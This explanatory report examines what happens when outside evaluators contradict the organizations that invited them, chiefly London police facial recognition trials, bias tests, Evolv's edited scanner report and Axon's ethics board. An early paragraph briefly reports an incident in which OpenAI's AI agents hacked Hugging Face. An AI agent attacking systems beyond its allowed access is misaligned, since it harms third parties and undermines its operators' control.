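# What happens when commissioned independent evaluators contradict the deploying organization

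## What is a commissioned independent evaluator, and where can the organization that invited it intervene?

Organizations that use or sell a technology, a drug or an AI model often ask outsiders to evaluate it. Outsiders may have skills that the organization lacks, and the public has more reason to believe them than to believe the organization's staff. But an outsider with real freedom will sometimes conclude that the product fails, harms people or breaks the law.

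London's Metropolitan Police was in that position in 2019. The force had let two academics observe six of its ten trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, analysed 42 matches and could confirm only eight as correct. They also thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. The force saw a draft and declined the chance to reply in print. After publication, one of its senior officers called the report's tone "negative and unbalanced", as Davies (2019) reported in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*.

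### Who the parties are

Accounts described the academics' role differently. Davies wrote that Scotland Yard, the force's headquarters, had commissioned the study, as did Forrest (2019) in *Police urged to axe facial recognition*. The academics' own employer, the University of Essex, called it "independently-funded" in *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019). Both descriptions have some basis, since the money came from a research project outside the police, but the researchers sat in police control rooms with the force's permission.

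A deploying organization is the police force, company or agency that uses or sells what is being evaluated and that invited the evaluation. Here, it is the police force. A commissioned evaluator is an outside person or body that the deploying organization asked to do an evaluation or gave privileged access to, regardless of who pays. An adverse finding is a conclusion that contradicts what the organization claims or hopes about safety, accuracy, legality or benefit.

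The definition of the evaluator is deliberately wide because an organization can influence unpaid evaluators in many of the same ways as paid ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers to study an incident in which its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they took no fee, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information from what they wrote, except the general terms of the engagement.

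Unlike commissioned evaluators, regulators can have legal power to demand documents and act on what they find. Journalists and academics who investigate from outside can publish without anyone's consent, but they see less. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. An invitation removes much of that risk but also gives the organization a say in the evaluation.

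The standard auditing terms don't quite fit commissioned independent evaluators. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) describes first-party audits, which a company performs on its own products; second-party audits, which a contractual counterparty such as a customer performs; and third-party audits, which ostensibly independent bodies perform, usually against a standard fixed in advance. When a company hires a consultant to audit it, some people call this a third-party audit, while others deny that it is external oversight at all, because the company is paying. On the strictest definition, an external overseer has no employment or contractual tie to the target. Few commissioned evaluators would meet that definition, since even an unpaid one normally has to agree to some terms before getting access.

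Companies have their own reasons for accepting the arrangement. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm safety claims, add independence of method, and supplement the developer's expertise. An assessor who is not free to disagree can supplement expertise just as well, but is less able to confirm claims or add independence.

### Where the organization can intervene

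Some intervention is legitimate. An evaluator who never talks to the organization will get things wrong, and some of what the organization wants to keep out of print ought to stay out. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don’t you forget about me*, separate constructive from destructive influence by asking whether the client is aware of what it is doing, whether the influence lowers the quality of the evaluation, and whether it violates scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence. The first question is the weakest, since a client can do damage without noticing, and an earlier Swiss survey that they cite found clients often unaware that evaluators felt under pressure. The third is the most useful to an outsider, who can't know what the client was aware of but can sometimes compare a draft with the published version.

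The organization can first intervene before the work begins, when it chooses the evaluator. It can legitimately look for rare expertise or for people it can trust with confidential information. It abuses the choice when it picks someone because it expects a favorable verdict, or passes over someone because they were critical last time.

The organization can also intervene through payment, by making the fee depend on the result or by withholding the final instalment until the wording is more favourable. Such terms are a bribe or a threat. A fee agreed in advance to cover the cost of the work is unobjectionable in form, though it may still influence the evaluator in subtler ways. SecureBio, which tests AI models for their usefulness in making biological weapons, accepts money for some assessments and refuses it for others, and discloses which in every public report. It never takes funding that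 is contingent on results.

Scope is the set of questions, dates, systems and people that the evaluator may examine. A narrow scope is reasonable when time is short and a few questions matter most. It becomes an abuse when the organization excludes areas where it expects problems, because the evaluator can then write an honest report that misses them. The best evidence on this comes from *Evaluation under contract*, in which the LSE GV314 Group surveyed 204 academics who had recently evaluated policies for British government departments. The share of reports that supported the policy was 23 percent where the researchers alone had set the questions, 50 percent where the department had set them, and 57 percent where the two had set them together. These groups are small (43, 80 and 44 reports), and departments may have kept tighter control over programs that were working. Still, some respondents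 described interference. One said the answer was "not worth having" because officials had refused to allow a comparison with a realistic control group.

Once work starts, the organization can intervene by restricting the evaluator's access to data and staff. It has good grounds for requiring that medical records or security details be read on its premises rather than copied, but not for cutting off access when the first worrying result appears or telling knowledgeable staff not to talk to the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that agreements with evaluators working inside an AI company guarantee them the same access as the company's senior staff who do similar work. Clear rights like these make it harder to narrow access halfway through. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can foresee every form of access an evaluator will need, so some of it will always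 depend on goodwill.

Data ownership is easy to overlook at the start. A hospital or police force should keep control of records about identifiable people after the evaluator leaves. But if the organization also owns the evaluator's notes, measurements and analysis, it can prevent anyone from checking the result or publishing it elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that giving the developer too much control over notes or records can undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

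Prior review, the right to read a report before publication, is where legitimate and illegitimate pressure are hardest to tell apart. The organization may legitimately correct factual errors, and if the evaluator has found a security flaw, the organization should have time to fix it before attackers read about it. But it can also use the review to try to talk the evaluator out of the conclusion. In the LSE GV314 Group's survey, 46 percent of respondents said that the department had asked for no substantial changes to their findings, 33 percent had received one or two such requests, and 19 percent more than two. Of the 89 who received requests, 5 percent changed nothing, 20 percent made the changes requested and 74 percent compromised. Reports by those who compromised were not significantly more favorable to the policy than the others. Many respondents said they had given way on wording but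 not on substance, which is somewhat reassuring, though they were describing their own integrity. Wording can also matter a lot. One team kept an unwelcome analysis in its main report after days of calls and emails, but the analysis disappeared from the executive summary.

A redaction right lets the organization remove specified information, such as personal data or trade secrets. Redaction can also cover information that is dangerous in itself. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points to its Canadian counterpart's proposal that evaluators state their aims and methods openly while withholding hazardous biological, chemical or cyber details. An organization can abuse a redaction right by calling an embarrassing number a trade secret. SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance, and it warns readers if its redactions materially affect the conclusions. Such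 disclosure is part of what one may call meta-transparency, the evaluator's right to tell the public under what conditions it worked and how they limited what it could conclude.

The organization may be able to delay publication or veto it. A short, fixed embargo gives it time to repair a flaw or prepare an answer. A publication veto, also called a gag clause when it binds researchers, lets it stop the report altogether. Sedley's (2016) inquiry into research that the British government had commissioned from outsiders, published as *Missing Evidence*, heard concerns that officials could also hold back a report by exploiting uncertainty about its format or review. Sedley, a former appeal judge, wanted the format and review process settled in the original commission.

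After publication, the organization can respond. A right of reply gives it space in or beside the report. If it thinks the work is poor, Sedley recommends publishing the work together with its reasons for disagreeing. An organization abuses its response when it misstates the evaluator's findings or attacks the evaluator's character.

Finally, the organization decides whether to invite the same evaluators again. It may properly end a contract because the work is finished or was bad, and planned rotation can prevent evaluators from growing too familiar with their hosts. Dropping an evaluator because a finding was unwelcome is improper, and the prospect of being dropped can influence a report long before it happens. Schmidli and colleagues observe that evaluators usually depend on future contracts. The LSE GV314 Group calls the result "docility", in which researchers accommodate the organization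 without being pressured to do so.

An organization can influence an evaluator without paying it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good relations with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this worry affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is the best reason for counting unpaid invitees as commissioned evaluators.

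### What can happen to an adverse finding

Six outcomes cover most of what follows, and one case can pass through several. In the first, the organization accepts the finding and acts on it, for example by withdrawing the product or changing how its staff use it; just saying that it "welcomes" the report does not count.

The organization can also dispute the finding openly, as the Metropolitan Police did. That may be unpleasant for the evaluators, but it lets the public see both sides' arguments.

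A subtler intervention is reframing, in which the organization leaves the evaluator's facts mostly unchanged but presents them so that they seem to mean something else. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports the academics' error rate of 81 percent alongside the police's own figure of 0.1 percent. The academics calculated errors as a share of the system's matches, while the police used all the faces the cameras processed. Both figures can be correct, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the academics' figure.

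The fourth outcome is delay, in which the report comes out later than it should have, and the fifth is suppression, in which the organization never consents to its release. Sedley thought delay could do as much harm as permanent suppression, since Parliament and the press need the evidence while a policy is still open to argument. A delay with no end date looks like suppression from the outside, so it may take years to learn which one happened.

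In the last outcome, the organization or someone acting for it dismisses the people involved, sues them, cuts off their access or threatens their careers. This can accompany any of the other five outcomes, so an organization may fix the fault and also punish the person who found it.

### Why the known cases give no rate of suppression

A suppressed report becomes known only when the suppression fails. In 2007 the British home secretary withheld research that did not support a plan to deny visas to spouses when either partner was under 21. Sedley's inquiry knew of the case from a Supreme Court judgment, and without the lawsuit the research might have stayed hidden.

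Sedley had hoped to begin by counting what research the government had commissioned and what it had published, but no complete record existed. The Foreign Office and the Department of Energy and Climate Change did not know what research they had commissioned. The inquiry therefore had to start from cases that the press or others had already reported. It found good evidence of delay and no recent evidence of indefinite suppression, but the second finding is weak because nobody can notice a missing study if the department can't list the studies it commissioned.

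Surveys of evaluators help a little. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) sent an anonymous questionnaire to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37 percent answered. Of these, 42 percent said they had been pressured to misrepresent findings, usually to make them look better than the evaluator thought they were, and 70 percent of that group had been pressured more than once. Pressure is therefore common, at least among those who replied, but the figure doesn't distinguish evaluators who refused and published in full from those whose reports never appeared. The LSE GV314 Group's survey took 251 of its 357 names from reports that were already online, so it was unlikely to reach a researcher whose only report the government had withheld.

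The known cases also underrepresent the best outcomes, as well as the worst. When an organization quietly accepts a finding and repairs the fault, newspapers have no dispute to cover, and there may be no public report either. Nobody can say which group is more underrepresented. As a remedy, Sedley proposed a single public register of all research that the government commissions from outsiders. To help prevent suppression, it would have to list each study when the contract is signed, before either side knows the findings.

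## How did British police respond when researchers found fault with live facial recognition?

The dispute between the Metropolitan Police and the researchers Fussey and Murray left an unusually full public record. Fussey and Murray published their evidence, the force responded in the press, and other evaluators later tested newer software for police in London and elsewhere.

### How the technology works

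A deployment begins with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. In the London trials, officers mounted cameras on poles or on a van and streamed the video to a control room. Software there located each face, converted it into a digital signature and scored its similarity to the signatures of people on the watchlist. When a score passed a threshold, the software sent an alert showing the two pictures side by side. If an officer judged the match credible, colleagues on the street stopped the person and checked their identity.

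Police choose the threshold. If they lower it, the software recognizes more of the wanted people who walk past but raises more false alerts. A longer watchlist also increases false alerts, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it.

### Who paid for the London study, and what the researchers did

The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of academic research, paid for Fussey and Murray's work through a human rights project at the University of Essex. The Met paid for the trials but not the study, so the university was right to call the study independently funded. The force had commissioned it only in the loose sense that it gave the researchers access and agreed a schedule with them. In South Wales, by contrast, the Home Office paid for most of the local force's trials and made an independent evaluation a condition of the funding.

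The researchers had good access. Fussey watched six deployments from start to finish between June 2018 and February 2019, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. He sat with the officers who judged the alerts, talked to those who made the stops, and attended briefings and debriefings. Murray led the legal analysis, working from documents the Met supplied. Nobody in the force refused to speak to them. But they joined only after the fourth of the ten deployments, so they could not examine in detail why the Met had decided to run trials on the public.

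Before publishing, the researchers conferred with the Met's technical reviewers so that both reports would use the same statistics. The argument that followed was therefore about how to interpret them.

### Two error rates from the same alerts

The software raised 46 alerts in the six trials. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one that flagged the same person a second time, which left 42. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, the software had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

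Nobody had verified 81 percent of the alerts as correct (34 of 42), but newspapers reported that 81 percent of the suspects were innocent. The 34 alerts include 20 people whose identity no officer checked, and Fussey and Murray warned in a footnote against reading the figure as a count of errors. The share of wrong alerts could be anywhere from 33 percent, if only the 14 proven errors were wrong, to 81 percent. It is probably closer to 81 percent, since officers usually had some visible reason for rejecting a match.

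The researchers preferred to rely on the 22 completed identity checks, 14 of which (64 percent) showed that the software had picked the wrong person. This is the firmest figure in the report. It reflects badly on the human check as well as the software, because an officer had judged all 14 matches credible before the stop. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene". In Romford, for instance, street officers with handheld devices often overruled the control room when it decided against a stop, but never when it decided in favor of one.

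The 0.1 percent that the Met preferred, as Thompson reported, is a share of all the faces processed, and it is easy to reconcile with the researchers' count. If the 16 rejected matches and the 14 disproved ones were all wrong, there were 30 false alerts. For 30 to be 0.1 percent of the faces processed, the software must have processed about 30,000 faces, or anything from 20,000 to 60,000 given that 0.1 is a rounded figure. Leaving aside the four people lost in the crowd, the two rates are then:

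- 30 false alerts ÷ 38 alerts ≈ 79 percent
- 30 false alerts ÷ 30,000 faces ≈ 0.1 percent

The police figure measures how likely the software is to mistake a passer-by for someone on the watchlist. An officer weighing an alert needs the higher figure, which also matters a good deal to the person about to be stopped. The two differ so much because few people in a crowd are wanted, and even a tiny error rate among the rest can produce more false alerts than there are wanted people to find.

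Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reported an extreme case in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). It said the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The error rate was about 0.0003 percent as a share of faces scanned, which is the Met's method, and 100 percent as a share of alerts. Neither rate accounts for how many wanted people the software missed, so the police could not use either to judge whether the pilot had been worth running.

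### The legal findings

Under human rights law, the police may interfere with privacy only if they act in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and do no more than is "necessary in a democratic society". Fussey and Murray doubted that the trials were in accordance with the law or necessary.

No statute explicitly authorized live facial recognition. The Met's legal documents cited six sources of law, but the researchers thought only two, the common law and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, could imply a power to use it. Both were so general that the public could hardly foresee when or how the police would scan their faces, and the force had not published clear guidance explaining this.

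The researchers found no document that properly justified the trials as necessary. The Met had not seriously considered less intrusive alternatives, and its criteria for putting people on the watchlist were unclear. Officers gave conflicting accounts of what "wanted" meant. Some entries were out of date, so the software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser ones. The Met regarded public consent as fundamental to the trials, but officers sometimes treated people who avoided the cameras as suspicious, and at one site avoiding the cameras meant an 18-minute detour.

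### What the Met said and did

The researchers called on the force to stop all live trials until it had dealt with these problems. The Met had declined to reply in the report but responded in the press. Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball complained about the report's tone, called the deployments successful and said the force had "a legal basis for this pilot period", The Justice Gap reported. He did not dispute the alert counts in the remarks that newspapers carried.

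His legal claim was compatible with much of what the researchers had written. In May 2019, the force had acknowledged, in a reply to an ethics panel published by the Greater London Authority, that there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology. The Met thought its general powers were enough, but Fussey and Murray thought a court might well disagree.

The Met did not suspend the technology. It moved from trials to operational use in 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. Early results resembled those of the trials. At a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, the software processed 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false, according to Big Brother Watch.

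Court rulings have since partly supported both the police and their critics. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face the force had probably scanned. The judges held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Fussey and Murray had made a similar complaint about the London watchlists. The judges also held that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

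No court ruled on the London trials themselves, however. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court later found the force's current policy compatible with human rights law. That policy was written after the trials, so the decision does not settle whether the researchers were right about the 2018 and 2019 trials.

The government has moved toward the researchers' view that the technology needs its own law. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers describe the existing requirements as a "patchwork". They promise a specific law, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that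 the Police Reform Bill would introduce the changes. These were still proposals in November 2026, more than seven years after Fussey and Murray's report.

The software has become much more accurate. The Met counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports 962 arrests and ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false. But eight of the ten people were Black, and by then the main dispute was about bias.

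### The laboratory tests and the claim of no bias

The Met had itself commissioned tests for bias. It won Home Office funding for them in August 2021, and at the end of that year the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, received a contract to test the software for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results.

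In the summer of 2022, about 400 actors and police cadets walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against two sets of photographs. One set showed the participants, so the testers could measure how often the software recognized them. The other contained about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people, so any match with a participant was a false alert. This design avoided a problem that had limited Fussey and Murray, who could not check the software's results for anyone officers hadn't stopped and identified.

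At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognized participants 89 percent of the time. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would falsely flag about one passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version had recognized them 72 percent of the time and falsely flagged about one passer-by in 1,000, with shorter watchlists.

Mansfield's results on bias depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.64 there were no false alerts. One participant had a false alert at 0.62 and seven did at 0.60, too few for any imbalance between ethnic groups to be statistically significant. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false alerts, and they disproportionately affected Black participants. Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.6 and above, and recommended that the police use thresholds in that range where they could.

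One careful police summary of these tests reported only that differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings. The Metropolitan Police has since gone further, citing the tests in its statement on the judicial review as confirmation that the technology "performs consistently across demographic groups" at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64.

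In August 2025, Fussey objected to the Met's claims of an absence of bias, pointing to the choice of threshold and the small number of false alerts. The test did produce too few false alerts to support those claims. Black people made up 111 of the 401 participants. If four of the seven people falsely matched at the 0.60 threshold had been Black, a Black participant would have been about three and a half times as likely as other participants to be falsely matched. Yet an unbiased system would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten, so the difference would not count as statistically significant by the usual standard. At 0.64, there were no false alerts to compare.

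The Met still has a decent defense. Mansfield did call the system equitable at these settings, and a threshold that produces very few false alerts will harm few people of any ethnicity. But the test couldn't distinguish a moderate bias from chance, so it didn't rule one out.

Eight of the ten people whom the software falsely flagged on London's streets were Black, which is harder to attribute to chance. Even if 40 percent of passers-by had been Black, an unbiased system with a balanced watchlist would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. But the software may not be the cause. Algorithms tend to confuse people with others of the same ethnic group, so a watchlist containing many Black people will generate more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for every group. The laboratory used a watchlist with equal numbers from each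 group, which was the right way to isolate the software's effect but kept this other source of unequal treatment out of the raw results.

### The national database

Police also use facial recognition after the event, comparing a still image, such as one from a security camera, with custody photographs. The Police National Database had more than 16 million searchable images by 2016. In 2023 Mansfield found no errors when testing this kind of search with the Met's software, but the national database uses a different algorithm, made by Cognitec. The Home Office and the police's chief scientific adviser commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2025) to test Cognitec's algorithm, and this time the laboratory found bias.

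The Home Office published the report and did not dispute the finding. It said it wanted to remove bias entirely, but that the police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public. It also asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected it to start before the end of March 2026. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, updated its equality assessments.

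An officer is supposed to check each suggested match, but the London trials raise doubts about how well this works. Software of this kind has already contributed to at least one wrongful arrest. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

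In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it had independently tested a replacement algorithm that was "highly accurate and without bias", and that forces could start using it in 2027. So the government accepted the adverse finding and is acting on it, though more than a year will have passed between the laboratory's report and the first use of the new software.

### Essex Police and the Cambridge study

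Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight, and commissioned University of Cambridge academics to test it. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. According to Wilding and Booth, the software recognized only about half of the participants who were on the watchlist. It recognized men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. One of the academics, Matt Bland, pointed out that a Black offender walking past the cameras would therefore be more likely to be caught than a white one.

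False alerts were rare, but four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The academics thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If the system were unbiased, at least four of six misidentified people would be Black about 4 percent of the time, so the evidence of bias is suggestive rather than strong.

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorizes the deployments, gives the force's own account. Jennings reports that, out of every hundred people in each group, the software correctly identified about ten more Black people than white people, but that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications. This may be because Jennings is describing results at a threshold of 55, the one Essex uses, while the six errors may include some from lower settings. Even so, the summary omits what the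 academics concluded about the errors.

False alerts and concern about bias probably both contributed to the pause in deployments, a more complicated explanation than the headlines suggested. Jennings dates the pause to 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. One involved a watchlist photograph so poor that the software should have rejected it. Another match scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75, so raising the threshold modestly would not have prevented it. Jennings also lists a pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge results, and the force told Wilding and Booth that it had stopped because of "potential bias".

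The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, disclosed it and warned other forces to guard against similar risks. The Cambridge report came out on 13 March, thirteen months after the test. In those months, the force asked the supplier to modify the algorithm, consulted its ethics committee and waited for a second opinion from the National Physical Laboratory.

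National police bodies had commissioned that second opinion from the National Physical Laboratory, and it came out on the same day. The laboratory reused the participants, photographs and video from 2022. In its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software recognized participants 89 percent of the time at a threshold of 55, far above the Cambridge figure of about half. The laboratory's test was probably easier, because it compared the video with good photographs taken the same day as the video, and the laboratory had told participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. A police watchlist contains older and worse pictures, and the people on it have no reason to cooperate.

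Like the Cambridge academics, the National Physical Laboratory found that the software recognized Black men most often (94 percent, against 86 percent for white men), but the differences in its test were not statistically significant. It judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 or above. The table shows the false alert rates it measured with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs.

| Threshold | Participants with a false alert | Rate, Black participants | Rate, Asian participants | Rate, white participants |
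|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Black participants had the highest rate of false alerts at every threshold that produced any. The difference is statistically significant at 50 but not at 55. The pattern is the same at both settings, but there are fewer errors to count at 55, where only three people had any. Fussey had raised this problem about the Met's software, and these figures illustrate it better than the London ones do.

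Essex's short watchlists reduce the risk. They average about 2,000 people, and for a list of 1,800 the laboratory expected one false alert in 57,000 passers-by at a threshold of 55. Even at a threshold of 50, the laboratory considered the software equitable with a list of 1,800, but not with one of 18,000. The force would therefore need to reassess this if its watchlists grew.

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55. The Cambridge academics had advised that the force could safely lower it, but the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, thought the small gain in identifications was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The force also set a minimum size for faces in watchlist photographs, and now reviews its alerts every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. By then it had scanned nearly 2.6 million faces, with 350 positive alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests.

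Of the forces described here, Essex came closest to accepting an adverse finding. It stopped deployments, asked for changes to the software and sought a second test, although it took a long time to tell the public. In March 2026 it said it was ready to start again, and Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reported that deployments were about to resume. Jennings also lists a further outside review of ethics, human rights compliance and governance, which Fussey and Murray are to carry out on a date still to be agreed.

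## What happened when reviews of other enforcement technology were edited, overruled or ended?

Fussey and Murray wrote their own report, so the Metropolitan Police could dispute it but not rewrite it. Other evaluators have had less control over their work, or less influence over what happened next.

### Evolv's changes to a report on its weapons scanners

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and museums. Its software compares what visitors carry with stored "signatures" of weapons, so that most people needn't empty their pockets. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that Evolv had refused to let IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, test the scanner. In 2021 the company instead allowed a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern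 Mississippi, which ran a field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio.

The test's terms favored Evolv from the start. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of emails and documents. A draft agreement names Evolv as the "sponsor" of the test at a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria, which the company filled in and kept revising until the day before the test. An NCS4 director who found the list a bit short suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in its sales demonstrations.

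Even so, after seeing the first draft in December 2021, an Evolv executive wrote that the "results appear lower than expected." Over the next three months the draft went through at least 14 versions and became two reports, a public one and a private one that Evolv controlled.

| | Private report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 52 pages | 25 pages |
| Large knives | Score of 1.3 out of 3; missed in 42% of 24 walk-throughs | No separate result |
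| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detected | No separate result |
| Evaluators' advice | "Full transparency" to potential customers | Omitted |

The public report gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. It combined eight tests of metal detection, including those for knives and small pistols, into an average of 2.7. If that is a simple average, one very poor result barely lowered it, because the other seven tests must have averaged about 2.9. Other criteria further reduced that result's effect on the overall score. IPVM pointed out that a red icon warning of a lost connection counted as much toward the overall score as the ability to detect knives.

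In tracked changes, Evolv's staff proposed deleting the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected", the 1.3 score, and an evaluator's observation that the scanner could not detect metals that contain no iron. They also proposed changing "will" to "may" in a warning about false alerts from umbrellas and similar objects. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, and NCS4 refused. But it changed another score that Evolv had called too low from 2.0 to "N/A". NCS4 said the evaluators had not observed that feature adequately, although its first draft had listed ratings from all three of them.

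NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly. It said it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, which appears to conflict with the marketing chief's email. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It mainly argued that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past the scanners, and it offered the full report to security professionals who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

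Part of that defense is sound. BBC News also withheld which knives the scanner had missed. But Evolv could have withheld the types of knife and still published the detection rate, or at least the evaluators' advice to be open with customers. Professional buyers could ask for the private report, but parents and concertgoers could not. Security is no reason to hide who paid for a test. Evolv publicly called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party" whose results validated its product, but NCS4 later said such reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities".

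The university mistakenly released the full report to IPVM in response to a public records request, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, and later refused to give NBC a copy. IPVM published its findings in the fall of 2022, and the American Civil Liberties Union helped it resist legal threats.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv for deceptive marketing. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarized the charge concerning NCS4, which was that Evolv had advertised the center's report as independent validation without disclosing that the company had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored the luncheons. The FTC did not sue NCS4.

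The FTC and Evolv settled at once, and a judge signed the order on 5 December. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv must have reliable evidence for any claim about testing or performance, and some of the schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The April 2022 start date fell within days of the public report's release.

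Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company estimated that about 8 percent of its customers could cancel, and said the FTC had objected to old marketing rather than to the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". That description is generous, because the complaint, in Ferguson's summary, alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. The FTC also cited an October 2022 case in which someone got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed a student with it. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

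Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay a larger sum, $15 million, to settle shareholders' claims that it had misled them about its main product, testing, contracts and accounting. The edited report was at most one part of that dispute, which began after Evolv's own disclosure in October 2024.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

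Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a better reputation for listening to outsiders. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and the Policing Project at New York University's law school provided its staff. The board could only advise, but it published its reports, and Axon had promised to consult it. On its advice, Axon kept facial recognition off its body cameras in 2019 and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

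In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to mount Tasers on drones and other robots. The members spent more than a year on a narrow version, a pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against it. Because Axon could still go ahead, the members also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

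On 2 June, nine days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to stop mass shootings by placing Taser drones in schools and other public buildings, with surveillance cameras around them. The board had never evaluated that use. Government Fleet reported that Axon planned a working prototype in 2023 and a full product in 2024, with a human operator making every decision to fire. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, said he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

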